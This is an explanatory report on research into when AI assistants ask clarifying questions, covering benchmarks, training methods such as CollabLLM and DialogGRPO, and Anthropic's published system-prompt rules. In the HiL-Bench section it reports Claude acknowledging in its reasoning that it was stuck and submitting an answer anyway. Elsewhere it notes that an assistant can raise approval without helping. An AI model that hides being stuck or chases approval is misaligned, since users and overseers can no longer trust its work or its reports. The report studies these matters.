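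On average, GPT-3.5's replies were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to include any of these. The people offering support asked a clarifying question in 3.1% of their turns and the teachers in 3.8%, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0% and 0.6%. The gap was larger for questions that invited the other person to say more, which the supporters asked in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%. GPT-3.5's few clarifying questions matched the timing of the human ones about as well as chance would. Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to preference training.

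GPT-3.5 was imitating an expert in these conversations, so the results may not reflect how people use assistants. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. Its best-known result is that people clarify three times as often as models do, but this compares users with assistants. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and assistants asked for clarification in 2% of theirs. The researchers also examined MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, and found that this person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

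The chatbots asked about as often as the human assistants, but they may have needed to ask more. Users restated or corrected their requests in about 23% of their turns with the chatbots, compared with about 7% in MultiWOZ. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the human assistants did so in 5%. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a misunderstanding also rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous message had done so. The tasks in the three collections differ, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, so some of these differences may come from the requests themselves.

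An ask rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many requests called for a question. To address this, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later have to clarify or correct something, or would ask for more. If so, the assistant was supposed to ask a question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at 27%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 25%. Across all the unmodified models, about 96% of replies were right when no question was necessary, but only about 2% asked the right kind of question when one was called for.

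These scores probably understate how well the models did. The prediction model was only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept the cases where it was right and most confident. One of the requests that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", which an assistant can usefully answer by listing the common causes. The test makes more sense for some other requests, such as a block of code with no instructions.

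### Models compared with each other

Tests of agents allow more direct comparisons between recent models, because researchers can remove a detail from a task and see whether the agent asks for it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks on which models performed reasonably well, deleted one or two details, such as which file to use, and gave each agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then ran 100 sessions with each of three models on some of the *LHAW* office tasks. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent asked at least one question.

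| Model | Tool-use tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Coding tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Gulati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | – | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 12% | 18% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked most often in every column, but the order of the other models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind GPT-5.2 on Pu and colleagues' office tasks but asked in only 11% of its attempts at coding tasks.

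Asking more sometimes helped. On the coding tasks, the option to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and completed 79% of the tasks with or without the option.

GPT-5.2 also asked more needless questions. In 18–35% of the altered tasks, depending on the collection, agents could reliably work out the missing detail without asking. An LLM judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the attempts in which it asked questions, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

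Gulati and colleagues also found that, on average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task and Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, which is late if the agent has misunderstood the goal. In a separate experiment on tool-use tasks, the researchers supplied the missing information at different points. When they explained the goal a tenth of the way in, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 44% when they explained it halfway through and 40% when they never did. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, perhaps because the agent could find some of it while exploring.

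OpenAI's models look quite different in another test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. Some information was missing, some was ambiguous, and some contradicted other instructions. An agent would typically discover a gap only after starting work. The researchers measured how many gaps the agent asked about, and how many of its questions were about a gap.

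| Model | Database gaps it asked about | Database questions about a gap | Coding gaps it asked about | Coding questions about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Here the two GPT models missed the most gaps, although GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in the other two studies. The difference could be due to a change between versions or to the different tasks, and the studies don't show which. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most gaps in the database tasks, but nearly three-quarters of its questions on coding tasks were about something else. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, because the simulated colleague recognized only the gaps that the researchers had created and would dismiss a question about anything else as irrelevant.

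Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for some of it. In this test too, noticing a problem often didn't lead to a question. An LLM judge sorted the failed attempts by type. In 45% of the Claude failures it labeled "alignment" failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

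### Medical questions

Health questions are a good test of whether models ask follow-up questions, because users may not know which details matter. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from 400 questions about mathematics, science, reasoning and medicine. One of their examples describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain. The altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. A model could ask questions for two turns but had to answer on the third.

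Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each obtained all the missing details before answering in only about 12% of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 21%. But Qwen answered correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 57% for Gemini and 50% for GPT-4.1, perhaps because the larger models were better at guessing what was missing. Neither larger model asked further questions once it had every detail, so their problem was asking too few questions. These figures cover all four subjects, and the rates for medicine alone may differ.

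HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, tests more directly whether models ask questions. One of its seven themes is "context-seeking", which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. The overall score is less informative about asking because it also covers skills such as recognizing emergencies and adapting the language to the reader. When Zhao and colleagues used their own judge to score 500 HealthBench conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.649 and GPT-4.1 got 0.645. These similar scores don't show whether the two models asked equally often.

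Users may well welcome such questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found, in four Google studies with 163 participants in total, that people valued being asked for context about their own health questions, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

### Why the comparisons are fragile

A single sentence in the system prompt can change how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues ran 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and varied only a note about the user. The model asked 186 questions with no note, 266 when the note said the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when the note described a busy executive. The difference between the two notes is larger than many of the differences between models. Compared with no note, the waiting user received 80 more questions, but the agents' average progress on the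 tasks rose by only about two percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues observed an even larger change on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for clarification on 12% of the vague instructions under the normal rules, and on 71% when the rules required it to use its first turn for clarification. GPT-4.1 rose from 18% to 65%. However, all the published rates are multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests that the test included only 17 vague instructions and that Gemini asked about two of them under the normal rules.

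Instructions can also make models ask too much. In a 2023 experiment, Shaikh and colleagues added a prompt to encourage grounding. With it, GPT-3.5 invited the other person to say more in 42% of its turns, up from 11% without the prompt and well above the human rate of 28%.

The tools a product gives a model also affect how often it asks questions. When Trinh and colleagues repeated their database test without giving Claude Opus 4.6 access to the database and the business rules, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, down from 61%, because it never saw most of the material that would have revealed them. A coding agent that can read a whole project may therefore ask questions that the same model would not ask in a chat window.

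How often a model asks also depends on the mix of tasks, as Anthropic found when it compared simple and complex work in Claude Code. Rates can differ even when studies draw tasks from the same collection. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts at office tasks in Pu and colleagues' study and 23% in Gulati and colleagues'. Gulati and colleagues used only seven of the original tasks and mostly removed information about goals and data sources, which may explain some of the difference. The wording of a request also matters. Pu and colleagues noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while leaving the detail out completely could make the gap easier to notice.

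Studies also calculate rates over different units. Shaikh and colleagues counted turns, Su and Cardie counted answers to single questions, and the agent studies counted whole attempts, which can involve dozens of steps. An agent that asks one question in every 50-step task would have a rate of 2% if each step counts as a turn, and 100% if each attempt is counted as a whole. Researchers can disagree about what counts as a clarifying question, too. When Shaikh and colleagues labeled sample conversations by hand in 2025, much of their early disagreement was about whether a question was clarifying something or asking for more information.

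Public chat logs are also dated. The WildChat and Bing Chat conversations come from OpenAI models that companies have since replaced several times. Shaikh and colleagues didn't have Microsoft's system prompts for Bing Chat, so they couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from the model and how much from its instructions.

None of these studies directly compares how often the latest models ask questions about everyday requests. The closest comparison is the HiL-Bench leaderboard from Scale Labs, which covers newer models than Trinh and colleagues' original study. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The gap between second and third is well within the margin of error. These scores don't show how often each model asked. A model that asks good questions about a database might also still write an email to a manager without checking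 what the user wants.

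## How models are trained to ask clarifying questions

Ordinary preference training does little to encourage clarifying questions, because raters compare single replies. If a user asks for an email to their manager, a finished draft looks more useful than a question about what the email should request. The rater may be unable to tell that the draft makes the wrong request, and never sees the better email that the question would have led to.

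Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this way of rating explains why models guess so often. There is some evidence for this.

### Signs that ratings discourage questions

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) investigated why GPT-3.5 asked fewer questions than human experts. They searched UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of ranked replies for preference training, and found a question in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They counted every kind of question, which would include offers of further help at the end of a reply, so the difference doesn't show that clarifying questions in particular ranked lower.

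The researchers also trained a model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example replies and then to learn from UltraFeedback's rankings. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage and had every copy write the supporter's replies in conversations about emotional problems. They then measured how well each copy agreed with the human supporters about when to ask, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 for complete agreement. The first stage had no clear effect on agreement. During the second, agreement about clarifying questions fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78.

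The evidence that preference training changes when models ask questions is stronger than the evidence that it changes how often they ask. After preference training, a Mistral model's clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9% of turns, while its questions inviting the other person to say more fell from 20% to 16%. Neither change clearly exceeds the sampling error. In another set of models, which had learned from human ratings, preference training reduced the frequency of questions and acknowledgments by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method. It reduced the models' agreement with people about when to use them by about 40%.

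These were small models from 2023, and companies may have changed their rating instructions since. But models still often guess instead of asking. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested, from small open models to frontier ones, asked a follow-up question about fewer than 11% of those requests. This shows that making models larger hasn't been enough to solve the problem, though it doesn't show that ratings cause it.

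### Waiting a turn before scoring

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed to score a question by the answer it eventually leads to. People could do the scoring by replying to each question and judging the result, but the researchers used simulated users, as follows:

1. Take a factual question that has several correct answers, depending on what the person meant. Treat each answer as the one that a different user expects.
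2. Have the model write six clarifying questions, and have another copy write a direct answer.
3. Have a simulated user respond to each clarifying question. It sees the original question, the clarifying question and the answer its user expects, and writes what that user would say.
4. Have a model write a final answer for each user, based on what that user said.
5. Score each of the seven candidates by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, rank the direct answer higher.
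6. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

The score in step 5 is

Score = (1/k) · Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer user i expects, ŷᵢ is the answer they get, and EM is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

For step 6, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which several of the methods below also use. It takes pairs of replies, a preferred one *w* and a rejected one *l*, and adjusts the model to reduce

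−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

π is the probability that the model gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected one becomes less likely.

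The earlier question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" shows how the extra turn changes the ranking. One user might expect Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, and another Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 one.

| First reply | Users with the right answer now | Users with the right answer in the end |
|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
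| "Do you want the actor's full name?" | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

After one turn, the direct answer ranks above both questions. After two, the question about the film ranks first, because each user says which film they meant and gets the right name. The question about the full name doesn't help, since the model still has to guess and gives both users the same name. It ties with the direct answer and ranks below it, because ties go to the direct answer.

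The same rule discourages questions whose answers the model can't use. If the model doesn't know the 2016 cast, asking which film the user means satisfies only one user. A direct answer also satisfies one, and the rule favors the direct answer in a tie. This is close to Tang and colleagues' rule for when to ask.

### What the extra turn taught, and what it didn't

The researchers first taught three small models to write clarifying questions, using about 8,000 examples generated by GPT-4, and then trained them further. They tested the models on 1,960 factual questions from AmbigQA, about 60% of which were ambiguous. The table shows the F1 score, which is high only if a system gives the expected answers and few others.

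| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on two-turn scores | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on two-turn scores | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because the systems in both asked every time and differed only in how the researchers had scored their questions. Waiting a turn before scoring raised the result by 4 to 6 points. For the single-reply scores, the researchers used an existing model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, so a lack of ratings probably doesn't explain the lower results.

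The gain over answering directly is harder to interpret. Asking helped as much with clear questions as with ambiguous ones. For Llama 2, the score rose by 13 points on questions with a single answer and by 11 on ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user knew the answer, which a real person asking the question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the expected answer, but a reply such as "the man who was also Winnie the Pooh" would pass this check and still reveal that the answer is Holloway.

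The models learned much less about when to ask. In the last row of the table, Llama 2 answered 44% of the questions directly and asked clarifying questions about the rest. If it had picked at random which 44% to answer directly, it would have scored 23.4 instead of 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

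It did better on a narrower measure, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice. This measured whether it answered directly when the question was clear and its answer would have been right. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask matched people's judgments more often, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers. It sometimes called for a question that the main model couldn't use.

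The method also allows only one question per request, and the model can't give several answers at once, as IntentRL does.

### Looking further ahead

Many requests take more than two turns. To write an article with someone, an assistant may need to ask about the tone, then the length, then an example to include. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to such conversations by scoring each reply on the simulated turns that follow it. The reward for a reply m is

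MR(m) = E[R(h + m + f)],

where h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation, and E is the average over continuations. In practice, the system simulated up to two more turns, three times for each reply. The reward for a conversation t has three parts:

R(t) ≈ task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score.

The task score measures the result, such as whether a program works or how closely a document resembles the one the simulated user had in mind. The middle term is a penalty for length, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For code and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens lost 0.5 points and one of 2,000 or more lost 1 point, the maximum. For documents, λ was 0.0001 because their length varies more. Finally, an LLM judge scored the conversation from 0 to 1 for how interactive it was.

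In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words using a particular software library. One reply is a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other is a question about such choices. A judge of helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on the task alone, because the program was wrong and the question wasn't a program. When the reward also included two simulated turns of conversation, the question scored much higher.

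Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model instructed to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% on the tasks, but the starting scores were low. One version of the trained model reached 16.5% accuracy in mathematics, up from 12.5%, and passed 13% of code tests, up from 11%. Its interactivity score for documents rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100.

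Unlike most research in this area, the project also tested the model on people. It had 201 online workers write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people took 10.4% less time than with the original model. They took 15.6% less time than with the instructed model, which one participant said asked "the same questions over and over". Another said CollabLLM made them think of things they had never considered, but it also asked someone to repeat information they had already given.

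This is good evidence that people can welcome a model's questions when they are writing something personal and have only a rough idea of what they want. It is weaker evidence about quick requests, because every participant had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant and couldn't take a usable first draft and leave. Participants also rated their own documents, and a document may seem better to someone who has answered questions about it.

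The researchers also took a version trained only on coding and, without further training, tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Other training signals

Two projects from 2024 rewarded questions through simulated conversations before *CollabLLM* did. They used different signals to decide which questions were good.

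*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) scored questions by how likely they made an ideal answer. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of 110 invented people and the ideal reply to everyday requests from each of them, such as how to prepare for a job interview. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, didn't see the descriptions and had to question a simulated version of the person. It held ten conversations for every pairing of person and request. From each set of ten, the researchers kept the conversation after which the original Mistral model gave the ideal reply the highest probability, and they trained Mistral to produce conversations like it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's in 72% of cases.

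The training signal depends on the quality of the ideal replies. In one, GPT-4 advises an astrophysicist to prepare for unexpected interview questions and compares them to the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A clarifying question that brought up the letters would make this reply more likely, but it wouldn't help her get the job.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model using labels that mark whether the right action at each point in a conversation is to ask or to answer. The method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, starts with pairs of replies in which the preferred reply takes the right action and the rejected one takes the wrong action. The model then writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as preferred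 only if the final answer is good enough.

With just 50 training conversations about financial tables, this method raised the model's score for choosing between asking and answering to 82, from 69 when the model was trained to imitate the same conversations. The score for its answers after a clarifying question rose from 44 to 57. Without the simulated continuation, the two scores were 81 and 50. The labels seem to have taught the model when to ask, while the simulation helped it ask useful questions and use the replies.

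Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also reward the two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer:

Gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

To teach the model when to ask, they add 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtract 0.3 for failing to. Asking about a clear request also loses 0.3, while answering it directly earns nothing. If p is the chance that a request is ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3 · (2p − 1) for asking and −0.3p for answering. On this bonus alone, asking is better whenever p is above one third. (The training rescales rewards, so the model needn't learn exactly this threshold.)

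The table shows how the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled 1,952 questions about financial tables and text after different kinds of preparation.

| Preparation | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Instructions to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Instructions to choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
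| Imitation of example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk, after imitation | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Neither instructions nor imitation taught the model when to ask. The imitation result is surprising because the examples included clarifying questions. CIGAsk did much better, but it still asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so out of every 100, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, and most of its requests would be unnecessary.

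Zhang, Bao and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that a reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question led to it. They removed information from real, complete requests, so they knew what was missing. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article."

Before the training began, another model that could see the missing information proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. This produced a map of possible conversations. A complete path through the map earned

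F1 − λL,

where F1 measures how well the final answer covers the user's needs, L is the number of questions, and λ is the penalty for each one. Every individual question then received the average reward of the paths that followed it, plus a bonus for the information it uncovered immediately. Because the map already existed, the training itself, called DialogGRPO, didn't need to run a simulated user.

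The trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked about more than 88% of the vague requests and, according to the researchers, didn't ask too many questions about the complete ones. This is the most encouraging result on when to ask, but the choice was probably easier than in real use. The vaguest requests had lost most of their content, whereas many real ones lack only a detail or two. The bonus is also the same for every missing detail, so the model is rewarded as much for asking how many bullet points to write, which an assistant could sensibly decide itself, as for asking whether the user wants a summary or a translation.

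### A small model that learned from near misses

A company may not need to retrain its main assistant to add clarifying questions. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes a small separate model trained to check whether requests are clear in a system that answers from retrieved documents. The model reads the conversation and either writes a clarifying question or marks the request as clear. The system can run this check before it searches and again once it has the documents.

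Training consisted of imitating about 3,500 labeled examples, with no simulated users or rewards. The examples included ambiguous requests, ordinary clear requests, and clear requests that look ambiguous. For instance, "When are the services of this division available?" seems to need a clarifying question, but the user has already said that they work in the Northeast division. The researchers found many of these deceptive examples by asking a large model to write ambiguous questions and then checking which ones the conversation had already resolved.

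The table gives the share of each kind of request that a model classified correctly.

| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Clear but looks ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, trained | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, instructions only | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

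GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous requests. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol identified nearly all of them, but it also chose to ask a clarifying question for about half of the clear requests that looked ambiguous. The trained model avoided both errors.

The near misses were essential. When He and colleagues removed them from the training data of a similar small model, its accuracy on near misses fell from 87.3% to 35.4%. Its accuracy on ambiguous requests rose from 84.6% to 97.1%, so a test with only ambiguous requests would have wrongly ranked the model trained without near misses higher.

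Training also seems to have helped the Granite model use documents. Su and Cardie found that most models asked less when they had relevant passages. Similarly, GPT-4o flagged 60% of the ambiguous requests that came without documents and 33% of those that came with them. The trained Granite model flagged 84% without documents and 100% with them. However, the two sets of requests were different, and the ambiguous ones with documents may have been easy to spot. People had written some of them to a pattern, such as "What are the park's opening hours?" when the documents described several parks.

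The small model was trained on thousands of examples of how these researchers separate ambiguous requests from clear ones, while the large models were given only a description, so the result isn't evidence that small models generally understand ambiguity better. It suggests that a company with a well-defined task can fix much of the problem cheaply. A similar small model reached 92.6% on questions about banking and 90.2% on telecommunications, two subjects that weren't in its training data.

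### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the small Granite model, all of these systems learned from simulated users who wanted something definite and explained it when asked. Wu and colleagues tried to make their simulated user realistic by telling it to save effort, make occasional mistakes and start with vague requests. But they also told it to "provide the necessary information" whenever the assistant asked for details. Asking almost always helps when a user holds back details at first and supplies them on request. Real users may have already given all the details they care about, or may not know the answer. Li, Wu and Meng likewise gave their simulated user full knowledge of what it was supposed to want.

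Training a model only with cooperative users could teach it to ask too often. In the earlier email example, asking was worth 2.4 with cooperative users, but only 1.8 if a quarter of them replied "not sure". If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 2, the model will ask when it should guess.

A model trained to ask questions of one simulated user can do worse with another. The model in *STaR-GATE* won 72% of comparisons with the simulated user from its training, but 65% with a second and at most 62% with a third. Andukuri and colleagues note that the replacements may have been worse at role-playing, and they recommend training with several simulated users. People probably differ from one another, and from language models, much more than these three models differ from each other.

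The rewards also measure the user's effort poorly. Zhang, Knox and Choi favor the direct answer only in a tie, so they prefer a question if it helps even one more user out of ten, however much it bothers the other nine. *CollabLLM* penalizes tokens, but a 20-token question loses just 0.01 points even at the higher penalty. A long draft loses far more, although many users would rather skim a draft than stop to answer a question. DialogGRPO penalizes each question, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty themselves and didn't measure how much an interruption burdens people.

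An artificial judge can reward an assistant for asking questions even when they don't help. *CollabLLM* instructs its interactivity judge to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and low marks to one that asks few. In its example of a top-scoring reply, the assistant responds to a question about the causes of climate change by asking whether the user wants specific examples or a general overview. Many users would prefer a list of the causes. The task score and the length penalty partly offset this incentive, but the large rise in interactivity is weak evidence of better conversations, because the judge counts asking questions as interactivity. Rewards based on real users' approval or usage would avoid the artificial judge, but an assistant can also raise approval and usage without helping anyone.

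A model trained only to ask good questions can learn to do nothing else. When Andukuri and colleagues trained a model this way, it lost the ability to answer, and its replies got worse with each round of training. They fixed this by also training it on its own final answers. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model began to make up preferences that the user had never mentioned, because those answers drew on details that hadn't come up in the conversation.

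Labels can cause a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues warn that their method treats each request's label as correct, and that errors in the labels can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. Careful labeling helps, but some cases are difficult even for people. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, two authors labeled the same 80 requests and disagreed about four, all of them clear requests that looked ambiguous.

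All of these methods also need a right answer, or at least a record of what the user wanted. That works for facts, database queries and code, but less well for matters of taste. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, built a system that helps people define qualities such as the "originality" of an essay. They point out that there is no reference against which to check a clarification of such a word, and that a description may be clear to one user and ambiguous to another. People may also notice what matters to them only after seeing how the system applies their description. Similarly, a user who asks for a "friendlier" email may have no finished version in mind for a simulated user to reveal.

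## What AI companies tell their assistants about asking

A company can change how a trained model asks questions by giving it written rules. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is mainly for people, including employees, developers and the public. OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Spec and tests how well they do.

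The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Outsiders can therefore compare Claude's instructions from month to month, but they can't do the same for Gemini, and for ChatGPT they mostly see OpenAI's aims.

According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, an archive of older prompts, Claude's published rules apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude. Researchers who test Claude through the API therefore usually test it without these rules.

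### One question, after an attempt

The February 2026 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has two general rules about questions. Claude should avoid asking more than one per reply and should do its best to address a request, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification. Anthropic had already given Claude Opus 4.5 both rules in much the same words.

If a user asked for the email about the deadline, Claude would draft a request for the old date, then check whether the user wanted to ask for help meeting the new one instead. This makes sense when a wrong draft is easy to repair, as the earlier calculation showed. But the rule also moves clarifying questions to the end of the reply, where they look like closing offers. "Do you want the old deadline back, or more help to meet the new one?" becomes "Would you like a version that asks for help instead?" Some of the closing offers that annoy users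 may be clarifying questions that the assistant has put off.

The one-question limit keeps a reply from reading like a form. It suits a quick request better than a large task with several missing details, where Claude would have to spread its questions over many turns or guess most of the answers. For large tasks, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's desktop agent for office work, instead suggests that users tell Claude to "ask me everything you need to know" before it starts.

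Anthropic has since removed the limit on the number of questions for one model, Claude Fable 5.1. Fable is a line of Claude models more capable than Opus, and its first prompt, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), included both rules. (Anthropic publishes its documentation in several languages, but the prompts are in English.) *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the rule about attempting an answer first but not the limit. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which includes the prompt of November 9, still has the limit, so in the fall of 2026 whether Claude had a limit depended on which model the user had picked.

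### Acting versus clarifying

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude much more detailed guidance on when to ask, in a section of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) labeled "acting_vs_clarifying". According to this section, people who leave out minor details usually want a reasonable attempt, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should therefore ask before starting only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable" without the missing information, such as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

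If a tool could supply the missing information, Claude should use it before asking the user. For example, it might search the web, look up the user's location or check their calendar. Once Claude has started a task, it should finish it, which includes searching again if the first results weren't relevant.

This is a high bar for asking, and it leaves a gap between minor details and unanswerable requests. Whether the user wants the old deadline back is more than a minor detail, but Claude could still write the email without knowing. On a literal reading of the section, Claude should guess. Guessing is usually fine for an email draft, but much less so for a task that takes hours.

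Under another part of the same prompt, if a user asks Claude to send a message or update a document, writing a draft in the chat doesn't count as finishing the job. Claude should first look for a connected app that can take the action. The published text makes no exception for irreversible actions, although asking first is most useful for those.

Anthropic may deal with this in the instructions that come with each tool, which the published prompt doesn't include. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools, the list included "ask_user_input_v0", which suggests that Claude has a tool for asking the user questions. If so, some of the most relevant guidance on asking could be in that tool's unpublished description.

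By November 9, the Opus 4.7 prompt no longer included the section on acting and clarifying. A narrower preference for tools remained. When a user refers to something personal, such as "my team", Claude should search for a tool that can identify it "rather than asking the user". To answer "did my team win last night", it would first look up which team the user supports and then fetch the score. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) shows that the company was already using this wording in May.

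The published prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 contain neither version. Their only instruction on this is for Claude to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification.

### Questions for particular situations

Anthropic sometimes overrides its general rules when a wrong guess could do serious harm. By October 30, 2026, it had added a rule on children's medicines to the Opus 5 prompt. If a user says an over-the-counter medicine is for a child and gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude must ask for both. It then looks up the label and reports the dose printed there. If it can't find the label, it doesn't give a dose and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

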